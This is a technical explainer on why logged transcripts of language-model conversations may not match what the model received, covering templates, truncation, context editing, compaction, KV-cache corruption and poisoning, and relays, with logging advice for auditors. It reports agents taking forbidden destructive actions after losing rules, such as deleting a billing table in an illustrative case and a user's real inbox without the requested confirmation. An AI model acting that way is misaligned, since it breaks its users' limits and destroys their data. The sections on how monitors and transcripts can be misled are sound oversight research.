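# When a model's internal record of a conversation diverges from the logged transcript

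## What a transcript records and what the model reads

A transcript, or log, is the stored text of a conversation with a language model. It contains the user's messages, the model's answers, and any tool calls and their results. People read transcripts afterwards to find out what an AI system did, and monitoring programs, many of them language models, read them while the system is running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, defines a system's monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well an observer can tell what the system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a chatbot or a software agent, much of that evidence is in the transcript.

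A server converts the conversation into a sequence of numbers, which the model reads instead of the transcript itself. While reading, the model computes a much larger set of numbers, which it then works from. Normally the transcript, the sequence and the computed numbers agree. But server software can shorten or edit the conversation before the model reads it, and a hardware fault or an intruder can alter the computed numbers afterwards. In both cases, the stored transcript can remain unchanged.

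### From messages to tokens

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation and special markers. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, according to the configuration file from its developer, Qwen. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, including the conversation so far and the answer in progress.

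An application usually sends the server a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". The server turns the list into one token sequence with a chat template, a short script that comes with the model and puts marker tokens around each message. If the model has tools, the server also inserts their definitions. The assembled prompt is the exact token sequence the model receives after the server has applied the template and any tool definitions, edits and summaries.

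Some of that sequence doesn't come from the messages. The template for Qwen3-8B has a switch, on by default, that controls whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Qwen documents the switch as a setting of the template call, separate from the message list. With the switch off, the template puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer. Two requests with identical messages can therefore give the model different tokens, and a log that holds only the messages doesn't show the difference.

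### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

The model processes a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the assembled prompt and computes an internal representation of every token. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the sequence it uses to generate the next.

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the sequence. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, give the standard form. At each layer of the network the model has one vector per token, and these vectors make up the rows of a matrix $H$. Learned matrices turn $H$ into queries, keys and values:

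$$Q = HW_Q, \qquad K = HW_K, \qquad V = HW_V$$

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. $M$ is the causal mask, which is zero for a token's own position and all earlier ones and minus infinity for later ones, so that no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones. Each layer of a model runs many such operations, called heads, in parallel.

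The formula is easier to interpret for a single token. The attention output at position $t$ is a weighted average of value vectors:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

This computation uses only the key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ of each earlier token $i$, not the word itself or its token number. Because of the causal mask, later tokens don't change $k_i$ and $v_i$, so the server can store them once, in the KV cache, and reuse them for the rest of the answer. Prefill fills the cache for the prompt, and decoding adds one more set of keys and values for every token the model writes.

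The numerical state through which the model has access to the earlier conversation can be called its internal record, and the KV cache is the main part of it. After prefill, editing the text of an earlier turn would not change the answer, but editing the cached vectors could, even with the text unchanged.

A cached entry is right or wrong only relative to everything that preceded its token in the prompt, so no one can check it against its own word alone. Above the first layer, a token's key and value come from vectors that already mix in the tokens before it. Zhu and colleagues express this as an inequality between two caches for the same passage, one computed with other text in front of it and one computed for the passage alone.

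### The two equalities behind monitoring

Anyone who treats a transcript as evidence of what the model was responding to assumes two things. Let $T$ be the logged transcript, $P$ the assembled prompt, $C$ the KV cache the model actually used, and $F(P)$ the cache that prefilling $P$ from scratch would produce. The assumptions are

$$T = P \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \approx F(P)$$

The first equality is that the logged text equals the assembled prompt. To meet this literally, the log would have to include the template's markers and the tool definitions, or at least the settings from which a reader could rebuild them. An assembly mismatch occurs when the assembled prompt differs from the logged transcript. Compaction is a common cause. The server replaces older turns with a shorter summary so that the conversation fits the context window, but the log may still show the full turns.

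The second equality is that the internal record matches what prefilling the assembled prompt would produce, within rounding error. A larger difference is a state mismatch. Prompt caching, which reuses an earlier request's KV cache when the opening tokens are identical, can cause a mismatch if the server fetches the state for the wrong text. Damaged memory can also cause one. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in the cached values of Qwen3-8B. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in a stored number, the typical effect was a coherent answer that differed from the original, which could be detected only by comparison with a clean run.

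The second relation is approximate because computers round. Most servers store these numbers in 16 bits, and at that precision the order in which a processor adds them affects the last digits of the sum. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models on school mathematics problems, once with a KV cache and once recomputing the whole sequence for every new token. The two procedures are mathematically the same, but in 16-bit arithmetic the outputs diverged in every pair of runs, even when the model always took the most likely next token. In 32-bit arithmetic the differences in tokens disappeared. A single changed token in an answer of up to 128 tokens counted as divergence, so the 100% rate does not mean that the answers differed greatly. The result does show that a recomputed answer can differ from the logged one without the cache being wrong.

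Rounding differences come from changes in how the computer does a sum, though, so they need not appear when it repeats the sum in the same way. Before injecting any faults, Yamamoto and Matsuura made 60 control runs across six batch sizes (the number of requests the server handles together), and every output matched its baseline token for token. Such a match requires care. For *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), the researchers rebuilt caches by running the exact recorded tokens through the model again, keeping the batch size at one and fixing the software versions and numerical precision. Someone therefore has to measure what counts as "within rounding error" for a particular setup. The measurement matters most for replay, which means running the logged input through a trusted copy of the model to see whether it explains the logged output.

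### Why logs keep the text and not the state

Saving the KV cache alongside each transcript would give an investigator the state itself to compare. The obstacle is its size. For ordinary attention, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, count the stored numbers per token as twice the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads, times the head dimension. The factor of two is there because each head stores both a key and a value. An 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128 stores

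$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 = 73{,}728 \text{ numbers per token}$$

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, this comes to 147,456 bytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 14.7 GB.

These are the dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Its configuration file lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Yamamoto and Matsuura describe as the standard one for KV caches. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the same layer and head counts, and Zhou and colleagues list the same 73,728 numbers per token. The model's 32 query heads do not enter the calculation because later tokens never use an earlier token's query. *CompKV* (2026) puts the model's native context at 32,768 tokens, so a 100,000-token conversation needs the extended 128K window listed in the technical report. At the native limit, the cache takes about 4.8 GB.

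English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the same 100,000 tokens take about 400 kilobytes as text. The cache is some 37,000 times larger. At 14.7 GB, it is nearly the size of the model's weights, which take about 16.4 GB at the same precision, and few operators would store that much for every conversation. An exact record of the assembled prompt, at four bytes per token number, also takes only 400 kilobytes, so size is a poor reason to leave it out of a log.

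The figure varies with a model's design. OLMo-2-7B, which gives every query head its own keys and values, needs 524,288 bytes per token by the same formula. Llama-3.1-70B has almost ten times the parameters but needs only 327,680, because its query heads share keys and values. Some newer models save more memory by limiting how many layers attend to the whole conversation. In the configurations that *ArchSpace* (2026) lists, Qwen3.5 uses full attention in one layer out of four and Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache, in the other three. OLMo3 restricts three layers in four to the latest 4,096 tokens. A quarter of 14.7 GB is still about 3.7 GB, so the argument from size still holds. For a model like Qwen3.5, though, the internal record includes state outside the KV cache, and a check that covers only keys and values would miss it.

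Servers do not keep the cache for long either. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, stores it in the graphics processor's memory in blocks of typically 16 tokens. When it needs room, it discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest. By the time someone opens a transcript to investigate an incident, the state behind the answer is usually gone.

### Accurate logs that leave out the reasons

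Most research on reading transcripts deals with a different problem, which is whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended monitoring this text for signs of an intent to misbehave, while granting that some misbehaviour would go undetected. The written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it gives reasons other than the ones that produced the answer, or the model can reason without writing the steps down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's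 control over what it writes in its chain of thought. AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

In all of these cases, the log can accurately record what the model received and wrote, and the reader still does not know why the model acted as it did. With an assembly mismatch or a state mismatch, by contrast, the reader is wrong about what the model received.

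Suppose a quiz question contains a hint that gives away the answer, and the model uses the hint without saying so. If the hint is in both the log and the assembled prompt, the log is accurate and the model's explanation is unfaithful. If the server added the hint after the application wrote its log, a reader can't find it there, and the fault is an assembly mismatch. Now suppose the log and the prompt both contain the hint, but a memory fault has overwritten its cached keys and values. This is a state mismatch, and a reader may attribute the answer to a hint that had little or no effect on it.

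Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, similarly distinguishes facts that the conversation settles from facts about the model's own processing. The study tested tools that translate a model's internal activations into English. A language model acting as judge read the transcript and picked out the true account of what a conversation contained from false ones almost every time, closing 92 to 100% of the gap between a baseline with no evidence and a perfect score. When the same judge read the translated activations instead, it closed 12% of that gap for one model and about 25% for another. The transcript could not show whether a hint had caused an answer, so Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint.

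So the transcript is usually the best evidence of what was in a conversation. But it can settle what the model received only while both equalities hold, and better tools for reading a chain of thought don't help establish them.

### Who relies on transcripts, and what they can see

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three occasions for oversight: audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. The people involved differ in how much they can see beyond the transcript.

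Operators run the server, so they can record the assembled prompt when the model receives it, and they have access to the KV cache while it remains in memory. Only they can therefore test both equalities directly during a conversation. Whether their own safety staff can do so depends on what the logging software keeps, which may be only the list of messages. A company that runs an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B on its own machines is an operator in this sense, because it controls the template, the weights and the cache.

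API customers, who build products on a model that someone else hosts, have the messages they sent and the responses they got back. They generally cannot see the provider's template, the text that the provider's software adds or removes, or the cache. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) cites a finding that leading providers hide their models' reasoning and return it to the customer as encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with each later request. The customer therefore stores part of the model's input without being able to read it.

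Outside auditors, such as government institutes, regulators and investigators called in after an incident, work from whatever the operator or the customer gives them, often long after the server has discarded the cache. If the weights are public and the operator kept the assembled prompt, an auditor can compute $F(P)$ independently. If the model is closed, the auditor needs the operator's cooperation. A transcript alone is not enough for either test, because each equality involves something it does not contain.

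## Logging the prompt the server assembled

The first equality, $T = P$, fails in ordinary operation, mostly through features that providers document. Several programs handle a conversation between the application and the model, and each can change it. Let $M$ be the message list that the application sends, $A$ the text that the provider adds, $D$ the tool definitions and $s$ the template settings. Then

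$$P = \mathrm{tok}\big(\mathrm{tmpl}(E(M),\, A,\, D,\, s)\big)$$

$E$ stands for everything the server removes or shortens, $\mathrm{tmpl}$ is the chat template, which produces one long string, and $\mathrm{tok}$ converts that string into token IDs. Many logs hold only $M$. To reconstruct $P$ from $M$, a reader needs a record of all the other terms, any of which can change between calls.

### Before the request leaves the client

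The message list can already differ from what the application stored. OpenClaw, an agent framework, caps each tool result at 16,000 characters for models with a context window below 100,000 tokens, and at 32,000 or 64,000 characters for larger windows. It also shrinks images before sending them. If the application logs the tool's output directly, the log contains text and image detail that the model never received.

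Reasoning often disappears at this stage too. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, warns developers that if they rebuild an assistant message by hand and omit its reasoning field, the model loses access to that reasoning. Until a 2026 change, *Preserve reasoning and replay tool history across turns*, Hugging Face's chat application, chat-ui, dropped the model's reasoning between rounds of tool use. It also stored earlier tool calls without sending them back to the model on later turns, so its database contained tool calls that were missing from the prompt.

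A client can also send less than the whole conversation on purpose. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes requests that contain only the new message and the ID of the previous response, with the server supplying the rest. A developer message in the first input stays in the history, but top-level instructions apply only to the request that supplies them, so a reader may be wrong to assume that the first request's instructions still applied to the fifth. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, and longer if they belong to a conversation object. After that, an investigator may have a response's ID but be unable to retrieve the response.

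### Templates, tool definitions and added text

The server's template combines the messages and tool definitions using settings whose defaults differ between models. According to vLLM's *Reasoning outputs*, reasoning is on by default for Qwen3-8B but off for Gemma 4, where setting a reasoning effort turns it on.

Some settings reach the model as text in the prompt. *What is reasoning* (2026) shows that in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, low effort becomes a short line in the system prompt. It also quotes a DeepSeek setup in which maximum effort adds a paragraph instructing the model to test its logic against edge cases. The effort value returned with the response is not always a reliable record of the setting used. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models explains that developers can change the effort partway through a conversation on supported GPT-6 and later models, but the response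 still reports the original request-level setting.

The template itself can change while the weights stay the same. On Hugging Face, voves, in *[FIX] VLLM reasoning with mm*, proposed an edit to a MiniMax model's template that would remove earlier reasoning from the prompt and leave only the marker that closes it. Recording the model's name would not reveal such a change, but recording a hash of the template file would. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the file does.)

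Providers also add text that the application didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation and, after each tool call, a notice of how many tokens remain. An agent that starts to hurry near the end of a long task may be responding to a notice that is missing from the log.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a larger hidden component, a system prompt that the user never sees. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, this prompt loads first and takes up about 4,200 tokens. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the prompt on April 16, 2026, limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, after one evaluation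 showed a 3% drop for two models. A transcript from those four days may contain unusually little explanation between actions, and a reader who doesn't know which prompt was in force could mistake this for concealment.

### Conversations that outgrow the window

When a conversation is too long for the context window, the server can refuse it or cut it. OpenAI's Responses API returns an error by default. If the developer chooses automatic truncation, the server drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, according to the documentation of OpenAI's Ruby library. Another version of the documentation, OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, describes dropping items from the middle instead. To work out which messages were kept, a reader would need to know which rule applied at the time, which matters because the opening messages usually contain the task and its constraints.

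It may also be unclear when truncation starts. In a forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that the automatic setting cut anything above about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, far below the models' limits. This is one person's observation, but logging the actual token count would settle the question for any given call.

OpenAI's Realtime API drops the oldest messages when a conversation reaches the context limit, unless the client disables truncation, according to *Class RealtimeTruncation*. Starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's API returns an error instead of silently truncating. With Claude 4.5 and later models, however, it accepts the request, and if the answer reaches the limit, the model stops and the response gives the reason. Chat interfaces such as claude.ai can still use a rolling window, so users may see earlier messages that the model no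 longer receives.

### Context editing

The best-documented case of a server removing text that the client keeps is a beta feature of the Claude API. Anthropic's *Context editing* states that the server applies the edits before the prompt reaches the model, while the client "maintains the full, unmodified conversation history". Anthropic tells developers that they need not synchronise this history with the edited version, so the client's history is a poor record of what the model read.

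The feature has two strategies, which a developer can use separately or together. One clears tool results. By default, it starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results. The server replaces the oldest results first, putting a placeholder that marks the removal in place of each one. The model's own tool calls stay in the prompt unless the developer clears those too. Developers can also exempt particular tools or set a minimum number of tokens to clear. If the server can't clear that many, it leaves the prompt unchanged.

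The other strategy clears thinking blocks from earlier turns. With its default setting, it keeps only the current turn's thinking once a new user message arrives. If a request doesn't include this strategy, the model's own default applies, which for some models is to keep all thinking. The same client code can therefore produce different prompts when the model changes.

Anthropic's responses include a field called `applied_edits`, which lists each strategy the server used to edit the prompt, with the number of tool uses or thinking turns cleared and the number of input tokens removed. In a streamed response, the field arrives in the final message event, so a logger that saves only the text would miss it. Anthropic's token-counting service also reports the size of a prompt before and after editing, which in its example falls from 70,000 tokens to 25,000.

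The receipt gives counts without identifying the items removed. If it reports eight cleared tool uses, and the log also contains the settings and any exempted tools, a reader can infer that the oldest eight were cleared. The receipt doesn't include the placeholder's exact wording, so this reconstruction gives the content of the prompt but not its exact tokens.

When a developer combines clearing with Anthropic's memory tool, which lets the model write notes to files, the model gets an automatic warning as the clearing threshold approaches and can save material before it is removed. If the log omits the warning, the agent seems to copy information into files for no apparent reason.

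With compaction, the summary may also be inaccurate. Context editing writes no summary, so recording what the server removed is enough to log it fully.

### Earlier reasoning that the model no longer has

Some model formats require the server to drop earlier reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write reasoning to an "analysis" channel and their answer to a "final" channel. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), once the model has given a final answer, the server should drop the analysis messages before the next turn. If the model's last message was a tool call, the server should keep the analysis written since the previous final answer, because the model is still working on the task.

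vLLM implements this by finding the last final answer in the conversation and deleting all analysis before it, even if the client deliberately sent that analysis back. In March 2026 a contributor, weiguangli-io, reported the behaviour as a fault in vLLM pull request 35826. In the example, a user asks the model to pick a secret number, the model's reasoning settles on 742, and the visible answer says only that it has picked. When the user asks for the number on the next turn, the server has removed the reasoning that contained it. Another contributor replied that the behaviour was intentional under OpenAI's specification, and weiguangli-io closed the request unmerged.

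So vLLM was working as intended, but a log of the request would still contain the 742. If the model answered 318, a reader of that log might conclude that it had lied, when it had no record of its first choice and was guessing. Anyone who looks for deception by comparing a model's earlier reasoning with its later statements needs to check first that the reasoning was still in the prompt.

Extra messages can trigger the same removal in the middle of a task. LMSYS (2026) describes agent programs that inject messages while the model is working. If the template cuts earlier thinking, each injected message moves the cut-off forward and removes more of the model's reasoning.

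By default, OpenAI's hosted models before GPT-5.6 do not receive reasoning from previous turns, though developers can change this setting on models that allow it. GPT-5.6 models receive any available compatible reasoning by default. A reasoning item can remain in the request without reaching the model, so its presence in a log is weak evidence that the model received it. Each response includes the setting in effect. When the API removes a reasoning item, the `input_transformations` field gives the reason, such as a turn boundary, a change of model family or an edit to the preceding history.

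Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems shows how hard an unintended removal can be to find. On March 26, 2026, the company released a change to make resuming a session cheaper after it had been idle for more than an hour. The client was supposed to ask the API to clear older thinking once, then go back to sending the full reasoning history. A bug made it repeat the request on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a follow-up while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

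The bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments masked it during the investigation, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It released the fix on April 10. The API had correctly done what the client asked, so examining the model or the server alone would not have revealed a fault. The `applied_edits` receipts, though, should have shown thinking cleared on every request instead of once. Cache counts were another clue, because each removal changed the opening of the prompt and caused a cache miss. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users hit their usage limits early.

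### When the same text gives different tokens

Even a perfect copy of the text can fail to reproduce the prompt. A tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, has one fixed way of splitting a given string, but a model generates tokens one at a time and can spell the same string differently. It might write "unhappy" as "un" followed by "happy" when the tokenizer would use a single token. For a token sequence $x$, it is possible that

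$$\mathrm{tok}(\mathrm{detok}(x)) \neq x$$

where $\mathrm{detok}$ converts tokens back to text. NVIDIA's *OpenAI compatible HTTP server on policy correction* attributes the problem to information lost in the conversion to text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the problem its usual name.

Templates add further differences because they work on strings. LMSYS lists trimmed whitespace, changed escape characters and repackaged reasoning, and notes that a message's tokens can depend on when the server renders it and what surrounds it. For example, vLLM's code for gpt-oss places the visible text of an earlier assistant message before the reasoning if the message includes a tool call, and after the reasoning if it doesn't. The code also labels the format of tool-call arguments with a plain word where the official format uses a special marker.

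Most of these differences are too small to change how a reader would understand the conversation, but they matter for the second equality because $F(P)$ is the cache for one exact token sequence. An investigator who rebuilds the prompt from text may compute the cache for a slightly different sequence and mistake the discrepancy for tampering.

Storing the token numbers removes the ambiguity. vLLM returns them for both prompt and output when a request sets `return_token_ids` to true. Developers wanted this for reinforcement learning, where training has to use the exact tokens the model sampled. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* sums up the practice as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", a rule auditors can follow too. Strands Agents' *vLLM*, an add-on for an agent framework, already writes the token numbers into OpenTelemetry traces, a common format for software logs.

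The logged token IDs need to come from the server's own call to the model, after the last edit to the prompt. If a logging program applies the template again to make its own copy, that copy is only a prediction of the prompt and is subject to all the problems above. Images need to be logged separately, because the token IDs that mark an image's place in the prompt don't contain the picture.

### Counting tokens through a relay

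Customers of closed models usually get text and token counts, not token IDs. They can be even less sure what the model received if they buy access through a relay, a third-party service that forwards requests to the provider, often at a lower price. Encryption protects each connection, but the relay decrypts the request before forwarding it and can change it.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent the same requests to the relays and the official APIs in October 2026, and repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. On one question, the official count was 36, while two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. In all three cases, 4,224 of the tokens came from a cache.

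A hidden system prompt would produce a fixed, cached surplus of tokens. Wu and colleagues caution that altered accounting would look the same, and they could not see what the relays forwarded. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, came from a service whose answers suggested it wrapped requests in a coding agent's instructions. Three relays had deficits of 97 to 355 tokens for Claude Opus 5.

In other tests, four relays returned tool calls in the first round although the request had forbidden them. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one service, and none in the second round. The researchers also screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests and confirmed no harmful additions. In the first round, answers to factual and reasoning questions differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the ten others. A different model, added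 instructions or changed settings could each explain this. The sample was not random, so these proportions don't estimate how common the problems are across all relays.

A customer can compare token counts with little effort and without the relay's cooperation. The comparison can't detect a substitution with the same number of tokens, and a relay that adds text can also report a false count. A customer who needs the log as evidence has good reason to send requests directly to the provider.

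### What to record for each call

An operator can record all of the following fields. An API customer can record most of them, but not the token numbers or the provider's template.

- The token numbers of the assembled prompt and the output, with the tokenizer version.
- The complete request as sent, including any ID that refers to history on the server, and a copy of that history.
- The model version, a hash of the chat template, and every template setting, including changes of reasoning effort during the conversation.
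- The full system prompt and tool definitions, or hashes that point to stored copies, with the version of the client software.
- The settings for truncation, context editing and earlier reasoning, together with what the server reported doing: `applied_edits`, the effective reasoning mode and any `input_transformations`.
- Token counts for input, output, and cache reads and writes. A count before editing is useful if the provider offers one.
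- Each tool result as the tool produced it and as the client sent it, and a hash of each image after resizing.
- The complete response, including encrypted items, the stop reason and the request ID.
- The address that received the request, and whether it belonged to the provider or a relay.

An investigator who has the token numbers can test the first equality mechanically by decoding them, comparing the result with the transcript, and looking for a recorded edit, setting or addition that explains each difference. Any difference without a recorded explanation is an unexplained assembly mismatch. Without the token numbers, the investigator can predict the prompt's length from the other fields and compare it with the reported count.

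### One agent turn, as logged and as received

The example below is illustrative, with invented numbers. A company's agent has answered one question about a database and is now working on a second request, to delete unused tables. It has made 11 tool calls, the second of which opened a rules file that forbids deleting anything from the billing tables. The developer has turned on both of Anthropic's context-editing strategies with their default settings.

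| Part of the conversation | Client's log | Assembled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, user messages and first answer | 700 tokens | The same 700 tokens |
| Tool definitions | Not logged | 2,400 tokens |
| Token budget and usage notices | Not logged | 240 tokens |
| The agent's 11 tool calls | 3,300 tokens | The same 3,300 tokens |
| Tool results 1–8, including the rules file | 72,000 tokens | Eight placeholders, 160 tokens |
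| Tool results 9–11 | 30,000 tokens | The same 30,000 tokens |
| Thinking from the first turn | Encrypted blocks, 6,000 tokens | Removed |
| Thinking from the current turn | Encrypted blocks, 2,000 tokens | The same 2,000 tokens, decrypted |
| Total | 114,000 tokens | 38,800 tokens |

The agent then deletes a billing table. According to the client's log, it had read the rule against this and broke it anyway. But the rule is missing from the assembled prompt, which has only the call that opened the rules file and a placeholder next to it. The agent could have opened the file again and didn't, which is a different failure from knowingly breaking a rule and needs a different remedy. If the log includes the receipt, the reader can see that eight tool uses were cleared and work out that the rules file was among them.

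## Checking what survives when the context is compressed

When a server clears an old tool result, it leaves a placeholder, and a receipt can show how many it cleared. Compression is harder to check. Software compresses long conversations in two ways, and with either one, an instruction that appears in the log may no longer reach the model. Compaction replaces older turns with a summary, which produces an assembly mismatch. Cache compression leaves the prompt unchanged but deletes or coarsens the keys and values that the model computed from it, which produces a state mismatch. A log can include the summary, but changes to the cache don't appear in any text.

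### How compaction works

The Claude API offers compaction as a server feature. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the beta version dated January 2026, which starts once the prompt exceeds a set number of tokens, 150,000 by default. Claude writes a summary of the conversation so far, the API returns it to the client in a marked block, and Claude continues from the summary. The client keeps adding to its full message list, which then holds both the old turns and the summary, but on each later request the API drops everything before the block.

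A newer version lets the application decide when to compact. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the application requests a summary and replaces the summarized turns with the returned block. It can keep the latest turns word for word and continue working while Claude writes the summary. If it continues working, the block arrives after several turns that it doesn't cover, so a logger needs to record which request first used the block.

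Other programs differ mainly in when they compact and what they keep. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, say coding agents usually compact when the context window is 90 to 95% full. Inspect, the evaluation software from UK AISI, defaults to 90% when it uses a provider's own compaction, so the transcripts of safety tests can have this problem too. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat service in which users choose the percentage and the model receives the summary plus the most recent messages verbatim.

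The summariser's instructions affect what survives. Anthropic's default prompt in the January version specifies a summary that lets the model continue the task, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. It doesn't mention standing rules. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely. Some providers encrypt the compacted history they return, so the customer can't read what it contains.

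### When the summary omits a rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how agents behave after a summary replaces the turn that contained a rule. Each test session opens with the rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some harmless work, the agent receives a request that it would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. The agent answers with a single tool call, and a program, rather than a language model, checks the call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address.

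The main experiment crossed nine tasks with seven models and seven conditions, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the rule in full view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. When Chen left the rule out from the start, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction undid much, but not all, of the rule's effect.

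Violation rates after compaction varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%, GPT-5.4-mini 41%, Qwen3.6-27B 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 4% and GLM-5.1 zero. DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than when it had never been given the rule (59% against 37%). Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look like ordinary pending work. That is possible, but each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the difference is only 16 violations against 10. The overall effect is better supported. In a larger run with five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

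Chen then had a language model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. The models never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary had dropped it. These figures come from five models and include episodes in which Chen deliberately tried to push the rule out, so they show the effect of losing a rule but provide little evidence of how often an ordinary summary loses one.

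A rule might survive compression more often in easier tasks, which would produce the same split even if losing the rule had no effect. To exclude this explanation, Chen edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen restored the rule to the same summary.

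One model can write the summary and another can act on it, so Chen tested three models in every pairing, with 15 runs for each. GLM broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Its good score in the main experiment therefore came mostly from the way it summarises. But the agent matters too. Given the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations follow the summariser and not the agent. An investigator still needs a log that names the model that wrote the summary as well as the one that acted.

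The source of the rule also mattered. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 when it arrived in a tool's output. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the test software kept intact.

The kind of rule made a similar difference. Five of the nine tasks used arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on languages other than English, and violations of these rose by 50 points. The other four used rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. A safety test based on requests for obviously harmful actions could therefore miss the problem.

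The 30% figure depends on the tight word limit that Chen deliberately set for the summaries, so that the rule would compete with other content for space. When Chen varied the limit, summaries of up to 300 words kept the rule 88% of the time, and the violation rate was 7%. At 15 words, summaries kept the rule 23% of the time, and the violation rate rose to 28%. Chen argues that developers compact aggressively to save money, but Anthropic's default prompt sets no word limit, and a 15-word summary of a long task would be useless for most purposes. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when a rule disappears, but weak evidence of how often that happens in a particular product.

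But some existing software loses rules at high rates. With LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only the latest messages dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 runs. Outside content, such as a web page the agent has read, can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

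### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

The best-known case outside a laboratory is from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had set up OpenClaw agents on a computer at home. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agents worked properly on a test inbox for weeks, then deleted her real inbox without the confirmation she had asked for. She had to run to the computer to stop them.

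Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which Yue explained what happened. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was much larger than the test one and triggered compaction, and she wrote that during compaction "it lost my original instruction". A log of the chat would still have contained the instruction.

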